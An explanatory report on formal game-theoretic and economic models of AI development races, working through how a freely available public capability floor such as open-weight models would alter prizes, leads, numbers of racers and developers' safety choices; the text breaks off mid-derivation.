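# Formal models of AI races and the effect of a freely available public capability floor

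## What a race model is, and what a public capability floor would change

A formal model of an AI race is a mathematical description of developers who compete to build a powerful AI system first and can go faster by taking less care. Economists, evolutionary game theorists and AI safety researchers use these models to work out how much safety competitors will give up, and what would make them give up less. A public capability floor, or public floor, is a level of AI capability that anyone, including every competitor and customer, can use for free. Its nearest real counterpart is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

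Race models start from a commercial problem. A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments can face a similar trade-off when they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the reward for being first is large, everyone has a reason to hurry. A free alternative that is nearly as good might weaken that reason, but it might also bring in new competitors or leave the leaders with less to protect. We can't tell from intuition alone which effect is larger.

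### The parts of a race model

A race model needs players, a choice between speed and safety, a rule for who wins, a prize and a possible disaster. The players may be companies or states. Many recent economics papers model two players, while *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well.

Models represent the choice to cut corners in different ways. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. SAFE requires safety effort and moves at normal speed, while UNSAFE skips that effort and moves faster, one and a half times as fast in their main example. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the choice is about timing, and each of two firms either deploys its technology at once or spends a period testing it.

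Some models have a sharp rule for who wins. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, the company with more accumulated progress at the end takes a prize of 100, and a tie splits it. Other models use a contest, in which effort or a lead buys a better chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The formula that turns efforts into chances is a contest success function, and as Beviá and Corchón explain in *An Introduction to Contests*, it can also give each contestant's share of a prize that several of them divide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a typical one. When neither side races, the front-runner wins with probability

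$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where Δ is its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With no lead the chance is one half. A lead equal to σ raises it to about 73 percent, and a lead of twice σ to about 88 percent.

The prize for leading is how much more a developer gets by finishing first than it would if a rival did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the winner of a race that ends safely receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, so the prize for leading is W. The remaining 1 − W is base profit, which a developer earns whether or not it leads. When W equals 1, the loser gets nothing and the race is winner-take-all. Choi and Jeon's version is milder, since the first firm to deploy only gains a larger share of the market.

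Whether AI is winner-take-all is an empirical question, but modellers mostly assume an answer. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave an early argument that it may be. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs over nineteen years, from 1945 to 1964, and the later ones could still deter the leader. But if advanced AI greatly speeds up the development of further AI, a lag of a few months could leave a rival many technological generations behind.

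The last element is the disaster, an event that destroys payoffs, and it matters a great deal whose payoffs it destroys. In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, only a developer that skipped safety can lose its payoff, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it did so. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the disaster destroys the payoffs of both winner and loser. Shulman and Armstrong saw the problem that arises when a disaster harms everyone, which is that all parties bear the risk but only one gets the benefit of being first.

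When danger builds up over time, modellers describe it with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the disaster can occur only once.

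Gan also separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability. What a pause can achieve depends on this distinction. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), only advancing the technology is dangerous, so stopping ends the risk. In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a technology that has got ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

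### Why both sides may cut corners

A model with two players and four outcomes is enough to show how a race can go wrong. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), with "races" changed to "cuts corners". Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
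| **A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 2 by cutting corners. Either way A does better by cutting corners, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer to get 3 each. The bottom right cell is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The top left cell is not one, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by cutting corners. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

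Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table to dispute it. They think it captures the reasoning of people who want their country to race, and that those people overestimate the payoff of 4 for being the only one to cut corners. If that payoff were 2.5 (an illustrative figure, not theirs), a player facing a careful rival would do better to take care, getting 3 instead of 2.5, while a player facing a careless rival would still do better to cut corners. The table would then have two equilibria, one where both players take care and one where both cut corners, and each player's choice would depend on what it expects the other to do.

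Fudenberg and Koh make the same distinction in *Racing to Ruin* between competition, where a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, and coordination, where it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They open with two remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that. A developer could want a joint pause in either version of the table, but only in the coordination version would it still hold back once it knew that its rival had.

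### Where the models come from

Race models grew out of the economics of patents. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed out that several earlier models were not truly races, because no firm in them could pull ahead, and built some in which one could. In that literature, "hazard rate" meant the chance of making the discovery. AI race models added the risk of disaster. Shulman and Armstrong announced a game-theoretic model of a risky AI arms race in 2011, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published the first such model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Han and colleagues introduced evolutionary methods in 2019.

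Several economics papers followed in 2026. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's paper appeared in May, Fudenberg and Koh's two in July and September, and Gan's in November. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The autumn papers respond to an ongoing dispute. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up, and over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools such a slowdown would need.

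### Fixed floors and trailing floors

A public floor can be fixed or trailing. A fixed floor stays at one level while private developers advance, whereas a trailing floor follows the best private system after a set delay, called the lag. Both are measured against the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced system any developer has.

A simple example, not taken from any of the papers, shows why the difference matters. If the frontier rises by 2 points a month, the leader's advantage over a fixed floor grows by 2 points a month, and a leader that stops keeps the advantage it has built. If the floor instead trails the frontier by six months, the advantage settles at 12 points. A leader that stops then loses 2 points a month as the floor catches up, and after six months it has nothing that others cannot get free. A leader that speeds up to 3 points a month widens its advantage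 to 18 points. A trailing floor therefore limits the advantage a leader can build at any given speed, but unlike a fixed floor, it also shrinks that advantage if the leader stops.

### What a floor can alter

A public capability floor could change four quantities in a race model: the prize for leading, the size of the lead, the number of racers, and what a leader stands to lose.

A public capability floor shrinks the prize most clearly when the prize is sales. A customer who has a free model will pay only for the improvement that a better one offers, which is the premise of Jessica Taylor's post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024). When the prize is military or political dominance, the effect is much less certain. One commenter on Taylor's post suggested that a government might expect the first country with a large enough lead over everyone else to win. A floor would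 reduce that government's incentive to race only by preventing such a lead.

A floor may well do that, because it also limits the front-runner's lead. No developer needs to be further behind than the floor, so the front-runner's lead over the next developer can be no greater than its lead over the floor. Under the contest formula above, a front-runner with a lead of twice σ has an 88 percent chance of winning. If its rival adopts free technology that cuts the lead to half of σ, that chance drops to about 62 percent. (The paper does not itself apply the formula to a floor.) The floor makes this race closer, but the models differ on whether developers are more careless in close races than in lopsided ones.

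A free public floor can increase or decrease the number of racers. It saves a newcomer the cost of reaching the floor. Another comment on Taylor's post describes a government that thought it had no chance, but decides to spend heavily after learning from a newly released open model. Free technology also lowers the price a commercial entrant can hope to charge, so some companies will stay out or give up.

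A disaster that ruins a developer takes its base profit along with any prize, so a developer with a larger base profit has more reason to be careful. Suppose, in an example that is again not drawn from any of the papers, that a developer has a base profit of 100 and competes against one careful rival for a prize of 100. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning from one half to three quarters, but adds some risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Cutting corners raises its expected profit as long as that risk is below about 14 percent. If a public floor halves the prize, the limit falls to about 9 percent and the developer becomes more careful. If the floor wipes out the base profit but leaves the prize alone, the limit rises to 33 percent. If it halves both, the limit stays at 14 percent, because the limit depends only on the ratio of prize to base profit.

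### Speed and safety are separate questions

How fast the frontier moves and how much safety developers give up can change independently, though people who talk about "race dynamics" often conflate them. In Gan's model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power goes into capability research while their safety effort stays constant, so the model can explain speed but reveals little about neglect of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose a level of safety, but the model does not include timing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include both, and find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but can either raise or lower the risk that its arrival ends in catastrophe.

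Policy can also treat safety and development speed separately. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop. A public floor might separate the two unintentionally, slowing frontier development by making investment less profitable while leaving the remaining racers more tempted to skip tests.

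### Ten cases, few of them with a floor

Very few race models contain a public floor. In Taylor's, a free AI model competes with a paid one, first with the free model's capability fixed and then with an upgrade expected. Gan considers laboratories that publish every capability finding at once, which amounts to a trailing floor with zero lag, and notes that real releases do lag. In most other models, developers start from their own capabilities and no one releases anything for free.

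The ten cases that follow are eight kinds of model, a set of experiments, and the market for open-weight models. The question for each is how a floor affects the payoff from leading, the incentive to cut corners, and the racing itself, which may subside or may concentrate among a few leaders. Each model is presented first in its original form. If it has no floor, one is added, and the calculation is marked as this report's own. The experiments, including Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), test the assumption that players calculate as the equations require, since people in a laboratory may respond to being behind in ways that a payoff table does not capture.

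## Selling a model that is better than the free one

In May 2024 Taylor posted the simplest race model with an explicit public floor on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. She had seen people say that open models intensify the AI race, and she guessed that, if anything, they dampen it. She used "incentive to race" to mean a company's financial reason to train a more expensive model.

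### Total revenue and the gain from an upgrade

Let f(x) be the daily value, to one customer, of a model that cost x to train. There are n identical customers and one company that sells a model. If the free model cost x to train and the company's model cost y, with y greater than x, customers will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day, because they can have the rest for nothing. Over m days the company's revenue is

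$$nm\,(f(y)-f(x)).$$

A better free model always lowers the revenue of a company that stays ahead of it. Suppose a million customers each use a model for 100 days, and the free model is worth $1 a day to each of them and the company's model $3. (The figures are illustrative and not Taylor's.) The company charges $2 a day, the difference, and takes in $200 million. If someone then publishes a free model worth $2 a day, the company's price falls to $1 a day and its revenue to $100 million.

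It doesn't follow that the company has less reason to train its next model. Suppose it could replace the model that cost y with one that costs z and is worth $4 a day. The gain from upgrading is the difference between two revenues:

$$nm\,(f(z)-f(x)) - nm\,(f(y)-f(x)) = nm\,(f(z)-f(y)).$$

The free model reduces revenue from the old product and the new one by the same amount, so the upgrade brings in an extra $100 million whether the free model is worth $1 or $2.

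Things change if the company expects the free model to overtake its current product. Let the free model stay at x for k days and then jump to x′, which is better than y but not as good as z. A company that doesn't upgrade earns nk(f(y) − f(x)) and after that nothing, while one that upgrades at once goes on earning f(z) − f(x′) per customer per day. The gain from upgrading is now

$$nk\,(f(z)-f(y)) + n(m-k)\,(f(z)-f(x')).$$

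This gain is smaller than before by n(m − k)(f(x′) − f(y)). If the free model improves but stays below y, the gain does not change.

| Value of the free model, per day | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 throughout | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| $2 throughout | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $1 for 40 days, then $3.50 | $80 million | $150 million | $70 million |

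If the upgrade costs $85 million, the company goes ahead in the first two rows and not in the third.

The rising floor reduces the new model's revenue by $150 million and the old one's by $120 million, so upgrading brings in $30 million less than it would over a free model that stays at $1. One commenter on the post argued instead that a company expecting a free model as good as GPT-4 would hurry out something better before its customers stopped paying. This may sound right because an upgrade nearly doubles revenue under the rising floor and adds only half when the free model stays at $1. But the company pays for training in dollars, so it has to compare that bill with the dollar gain, not the percentage gain. A rush to release requires another assumption, for instance that customers who leave never come back. In Taylor's model, customers return as soon as a better product appears.

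### If the free model copies the seller

In Taylor's model, the free model improves on a date that doesn't depend on the company's choices, whereas a trailing floor follows the company's own releases. She doesn't work out this case, but her formula extends to it easily. If a free equivalent of each model appears L days after its release, and L is shorter than the m days the company is planning for, the upgrade earns its premium of f(z) − f(y) for exactly L days, so the gain is nL(f(z) − f(y)). With a lag of 60 days, the upgrade in the example brings in $60 million instead of $100 million, and with a lag of 30 days, $30 million. The gain still doesn't depend on how good the free model is today, but it does depend on how long the company can sell an improvement before others give it away.

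Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, similarly describe frontier models as infrastructure that loses its value fast. They estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its leading model, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the previous four months. The models that overtook GPT-5 were mostly closed competitors, but the calculation would be the same for free models. They add that a model can lose money and still be a good investment if it attracts customers and helps the company raise funds for the next one.

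### Rivals, overheads and learning

Taylor knows that a single seller is unrealistic. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, but she thinks they escape this because models specialise, so each speciality can be treated as a small monopoly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this, finding in usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure that models differ in kind as well as in quality. It also found open models selling for 90 percent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, so customers are evidently paying for something else as well. Taylor's formula does not account for that gap, because it gives a closed model no premium when a free one is equally good.

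Where models are not specialised, a second seller changes the result about upgrades. In a case that is not in Taylor's post, two companies have nothing better than the free model and are racing to be first with one worth $3 a day. The loser sells nothing. The winner can charge $2 if the free model is worth $1, but only $1 if it is worth $2. The higher floor therefore halves the prize for leading, even though the floor is fixed in each case. The free model cancelled out of the earlier upgrade calculation only because the company already had a product to sell, and the floor reduced the revenue from the old and new products by the same amount.

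Customers also differ from one another. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) reports that a pricing model by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin implies that low-value users will move to a cheap open model and high-value users will stay, while the seller cuts prices for those in between. Taylor's conclusions can still hold with such differences. If customers differ only in how much they value quality, so that each one's valuation is a fixed multiple of f, the best single price is still proportional to f(y) − f(x), and the free model still cancels out of the gain from upgrading.

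A more serious weakness is that she ignores the cost of running models for customers. She assumes it is small relative to revenue, but Sevilla and colleagues put it at about two thirds of OpenAI's revenue in the GPT-5 period. Running costs matter less than this figure suggests, because users of the free model also have to pay for computing. If both models cost the same to run, the seller can add that cost to its price and keep the same margin.

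Overheads have a different effect because the company has to pay them whether or not it upgrades. Suppose the company in the example has overheads of $150 million over the 100 days, and the upgrade costs $85 million. When the free model is worth $1, the company makes $50 million without upgrading and $65 million with the upgrade, so it upgrades. When the free model is worth $2, it loses $50 million without upgrading and $35 million with the upgrade, so it does best to close. The upgrade brings in $100 million before its cost in both cases, but the better free model makes the company leave the race.

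Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, reaches a related result in a model where a firm looks at the best free AI model and then decides whether to develop its own. The expected value of developing one generally falls as the free model improves, until only large firms still find it worthwhile. Large firms here are those with many applications that a better model would improve, so they profit from the model even without selling it. The result depends partly on Habibi's assumption that the cost of a new model is proportional to the quality of the free one, and he warns against taking his numbers literally. But overheads would also favour fewer, larger developers.

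Habibi also drops Taylor's assumption that the seller's price has no effect on the free model. He assumes that people who use the free model help to improve it. The seller therefore charges less than would maximise its immediate revenue, to keep customers from switching to the free model and improving it.

Taylor's conclusion is most likely to reverse if developers can learn from the free model, a possibility she lists among the things she left out. Learning wouldn't change the revenue from an upgrade, but it could lower the cost. An upgrade that costs $115 million isn't worth making for a gain of $100 million. If published weights and methods bring the cost down to $90 million, the upgrade becomes worth making, and a better free model has created a reason to race. Most of that saving would go to developers who are behind, because a leader already knows how to build what others are giving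 away.

It is uncertain how much developers can learn from an open model. One commenter thought that releasing a model inevitably gives the whole field insights into its design and training. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), writes that people who have an open model can use it but not improve upon it, because building a better one takes computing power and training that the download doesn't provide. As indirect evidence, Habibi found that after Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, language-model researchers' contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to other programmers', depending on the period and method. He doesn't claim to have proved that LLaMA caused the rise, and more activity on GitHub doesn't show that frontier models became cheaper to build.

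### Motives other than profit

Several commenters accepted the algebra but doubted that companies maximise profit. One described a laboratory that would at least slightly prefer not to advance the frontier. It can live off its existing product while free models are weak, but it has to push ahead when they come close, because it goes bankrupt if they catch up. Taylor replied that a simple dislike of advancing the frontier wouldn't produce this pattern. If the dislike grows in proportion to the lead over the free model, it scales revenue down by a constant factor and the conclusions still hold. She thought the commenter needed a company that cares less and less about each extra bit of lead, and the commenter agreed that some nonlinearity was needed.

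Suppose a company wants to earn $100 million over the 100 days and would rather not advance once it has that. If the free model is worth $1, the company earns $200 million from its current product and doesn't upgrade. If the free model is worth $2.50, the current product brings in only $50 million, so the company upgrades and earns $150 million. If the free model is worth $3.80, even the upgrade would earn just $20 million, so the company gives up. Such a company races hardest when the free model is close behind but hasn't caught up. A profit-maximiser wouldn't do that in response to a fixed floor, since any upgrade worth making when the free model is close was already worth making when it was far behind.

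Another commenter described a scenario in which prestige drives a race. Alice has the best open model and wants to keep that position, although she would also like AI progress to slow down. When Bob releases a great open model, Alice brings forward her next one. Taylor had listed prestige and recruitment among the factors she omitted, and her formula doesn't rule this scenario out. The race here is among the developers who supply the floor, whereas Taylor takes the free model as given.

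A third objection was that founders are unusually confident, so poor prospects may take a long time to slow down training. In the example with the rising floor, a founder who saw only a 20 percent chance that the free model would jump to $3.50 would value the upgrade at $94 million, not $70 million, and would pay $85 million for it. Such overconfidence delays the effect of a floor for as long as investors share it.

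### Governments that want a gap

Taylor's model has the most trouble with an objection about governments. A commenter raised the case of a government that rejoins the race after learning from an open model. Taylor answered that this was really a point about cheaper training, which would apply equally to a company that was behind. The commenter replied that the free model also makes the venture less profitable for the company, which would hardly matter to a government. Taylor then asked whether governments have such different goals, and the commenter pointed to the belief that a large enough lead over everyone else wins outright.

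Taylor's result can hold even when players care about their lead over rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models players whose payoff is their own progress minus that of their best rival. A free model that lifts the rival makes the leader worse off, but one more point of progress still raises the leader's payoff by one point, just as an upgrade was still worth $100 million to the seller. The result changes when winning requires a threshold lead. Suppose a country must be 15 points ahead to win and is 12 points ahead now. If a free model lifts everyone else by 6 points, the country needs 9 more points instead of 3, and it might give up or try harder.

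If the floor follows the country's model at a fixed lag, the size of the country's lead depends on how fast it advances. With a lag of six months and progress of 2 points a month, as in the earlier example, the lead stops at 12 points. To reach 15, the country must advance at 2.5 points a month or stretch the lag to seven and a half months. (This calculation, like the one before it, is not in the sources.) So a government that believes in the threshold has reason both to speed up and to obstruct copying. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and the evasion of export controls.

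Such a threshold may not exist. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled when feedback between AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment makes one bloc's early lead over another permanent, and when the blocs converge instead. A government has much less to gain from a temporary lead if the blocs would converge.

Francis (2026), who runs a company that makes AI for the police, argues that free Chinese models could destroy American laboratories' incentive to invest, and that the US government should then subsidise frontier training for military advantage. Under Taylor's formula, low revenue alone wouldn't stop a company from upgrading, so Francis's argument holds only if free models overtake each product quickly or the remaining revenue can't cover overheads. If either is true, the public floor would end the commercial race and leave a state-funded one in its place.

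### What waiting costs

In Taylor's model, free AI models take revenue from a company that is ahead of them, but they weaken its commercial reason to upgrade only if it expects them to overtake what it already sells. Taylor's model doesn't include testing or accidents, so it can't be used to predict whether the company will be more careful.

The formula also gives the cost of a delay, although Taylor doesn't use it for this. If the company in the example holds its upgrade back for ten days of tests and sells the old model meanwhile, it loses $10 million, whether the free model is worth $1 or $2. A newcomer with nothing else to sell loses $30 million if the free model is worth $1 and $20 million if it is worth $2. Once the free model is worth $3.50, more than the company's old model, ten days of tests cost the company only $5 million. So a better free model either lowers the cost of testing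 or leaves it unchanged. But it also leaves the company with less revenue to lose in a disaster. That makes a dangerous upgrade more tempting for firms like Fudenberg and Koh's, which weigh the proportional gain in profit against the hazard rate.

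## Teams that trade safety for speed: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model includes accidents, which Taylor's does not, but it has no customers or budgets, so it leaves out the prices and training costs in Taylor's model. It gives a simple rule for how careful the winner of a race will be, and several later models extend it.

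### How the lead sets the winner's safety

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s; otherwise it causes a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hostility, because e is the prize for leading as a share of the value of a safe win. The remaining share, 1 − e, is base profit.

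Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the lead of the most capable team over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth just under s − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat as long as

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

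The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race, which is Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.4 and an e of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.1, but winning would then be worth 0.1, the same as losing (0.2 × 0.5). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also give the runner-up's choice, which is exactly 0.1 in this example. The runner-up loses and so never causes a disaster itself, but if the leader were any more careful, the leader would lose to a team with a safety level of 0.1.

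### More teams, higher stakes and more information

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each of n teams draw its capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than skimping on precautions. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is no greater than e, the average chance of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e\,(n+1)}.$$

The paper has separate formulas for higher values of μ and for teams that know less about each other. With μ set to 2, they give these chances of disaster:

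| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams add danger here because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Lower enmity (e) reduces the danger because teams mind losing less. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it then wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind.

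In some cases, though, the race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if all capabilities are known and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also make the race slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

### Adding a public floor

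Armstrong and colleagues don't include a public capability floor in their model, and the calculations in this part are not theirs. A floor could help every team equally, help only the weaker teams, or make losing the race less bad.

If free technology adds the same amount to every team's capability, the lead stays the same and so does the winner's safety. (If it multiplied capability instead, leads would grow. A lead of 0.4 would become 0.6 if every capability rose by half, and safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.)

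A fixed floor that lifts only the teams below it is more dangerous. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.4 and the runner-up 1.0, with e still at 0.8. A floor at 0.9 changes nothing, because both teams are above it. A floor at 1.2 halves the lead to 0.2 and reduces the winner's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. A floor at 1.4 eliminates the lead, and the winner takes no precautions.

How much this matters depends on how many teams there are. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, a floor at 0.5 halves the average lead and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. With five teams the same floor raises it only from 83 to 85 percent, because the runner-up is usually above the floor already. (Both figures assume that free technology doesn't bring in new teams.)

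The model doesn't include time, so it can represent a public floor that trails the leader only as a fixed capability gap. If that gap is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the winner's safety is at most 0.25.

A floor can also make losing less bad. Suppose that a losing team can soon use the winner's technology for free, which raises the value of losing from 0.2 to 0.6 and reduces e from 0.8 to 0.4. If the lead is still 0.4, the winner can now be fully safe. If the floor has also halved the lead to 0.2, safety is 0.5, the same as without a floor. Unless the winner is already fully safe, a floor that shrinks the lead makes the winner safer only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than the lead.

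A free model that makes AI less profitable doesn't necessarily reduce e, because e depends on the ratio of the prize to base profit. Suppose a safe win is worth $100 million and losing is worth $20 million. The prize is the $80 million difference, and e is 0.8. If a free model reduces the value of a safe win to $50 million and of losing to nothing, the prize falls to $50 million but e rises to 1. With a lead of 0.4, safety then drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A floor reduces e only if it leaves the loser better off relative to the winner, and a cheap substitute for what they both sell may well leave the loser relatively worse off.

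### Openness and the room to pause

A few years later, Bostrom worried about how openness would affect leads. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considers what would happen if developers released their source code promptly and published their algorithms and ideas freely. He expects this to make the last stage of the race closer, because developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data.

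Bostrom's main concern is that a leader in a close race can't pause without losing its lead. Some of the work of controlling an advanced AI system may be impossible until the rest of the system exists. If designing and testing the controls takes six more months, a leader with a shorter lead has to choose between doing that work and staying ahead. Controls that make a system less effective create the same problem. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so a developer could use the safe one only if it had a long lead. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

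In the model's terms, this is an argument about Δ. Bostrom also makes an argument about e, though he doesn't present it as part of the same calculation. He writes that developers have less reason to put speed before safety the more they expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose. Openness now might help create that expectation by establishing a norm or commitment that is hard to abandon later.

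These two effects are difficult to separate. Bostrom considers a developer that is open while advanced AI is still far off and becomes secretive near the end. Early openness would probably do little to narrow the final lead, since the information would have spread by then anyway. But if the developer can change its policy, rivals can't be sure it will share the benefits, so e stays high. A commitment it can't reverse would lower e but make the race closer at the end.

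Bostrom tentatively concludes that closer competition is, on balance, bad for control of advanced AI. His argument applies less strongly to a public floor than to complete openness, because a downloaded model doesn't include the leader's unpublished methods or computing power.

He makes an exception for safety techniques, which he thinks developers should share as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. Suppose, in the 2013 model, that published techniques halve the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − s/2. By the same reasoning as before, the winner's safety is then 2Δ/e, twice its earlier level. (Neither paper makes this calculation.) A floor that halved the lead but came with these techniques would leave the winner's safety unchanged from its original level.

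### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also reduce e by agreeing in advance to give up part of the prize. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this to the 2013 model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how much the companies dislike where the money goes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause replaces e with

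$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If e is 0.8 and d is 0.2, a promise to give away half the prize reduces e to 0.44. With a lead of 0.4, this raises the winner's safety from 0.5 to 0.9. If a public floor halves the lead, the same promise raises safety to only 0.45, and the companies have to promise about 56 percent of the prize to bring safety back to 0.5.

A company could have reason to sign away so much, because a prize is worth little in a race that probably ends in disaster. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, two companies race with μ at 2 and e at 0.5. Without a clause, each expects a payoff of about 0.58. If both promise the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, and each gets 1 − d. Both therefore gain if d is less than about 0.42.

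A company that knows it is ahead can gain even more. If d is 0.2, a leader whose safety and expected payoff are both 0.25 can choose full safety by promising 79 percent of the prize, and its expected payoff rises to 0.84. Bova and colleagues find that companies usually have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

"Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" adds to the model a clause that commits the winner to donating much of any extremely large profits. It assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. With a public capability floor, competitors don't have to sign anything, and no one can take back a model that others have already downloaded. But the winner can refuse to publish its latest system, which is the one the losers would most want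 to share.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports sharing the gains, using a different kind of model, in which two rivals decide when to deploy. If they split the gains equally, neither has reason to deploy early for fear that the other will deploy first.

Bova and colleagues also point out in a footnote that the 2013 model assumes a disaster hurts every company equally, as it might if it led to a ban on the technology. The result changes if a disaster ruins only the company that causes it. Suppose the loser gets 1 − e whether the winner succeeds or fails. Repeating the derivation with that payoff gives the winner a safety level of

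$$1-e+\Delta,$$

with a maximum of 1. (This formula is not in their paper.) With a lead of 0.4 and an e of 0.8, safety is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The runner-up has less to fear from a careless winner, so it is less eager to overtake. A smaller lead still makes the winner less careful, but it is easier to compensate for. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2, reducing e from 0.8 to 0.6 is enough to keep safety where it was, whereas e would have to fall to 0.4 if the disaster hurt everyone.

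### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck in their model of two states. They use the same contest formula as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with the difference in scores as the lead and 1/m in place of σ, and call m the decisiveness of the race. When m is near 0 the result is almost a coin toss, and as m grows very large the winner's safety approaches the 2013 result. Risk is usually higher in more decisive races, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

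Luck makes a floor much less dangerous. Suppose a floor has removed the lead completely, and both states choose the same safety level s. A state that gives up a small amount of safety x raises its chance of winning by about mx/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e times s. The cost is x/2, since the state has an even chance of winning and would then face the added risk. The gain and the cost are equal when

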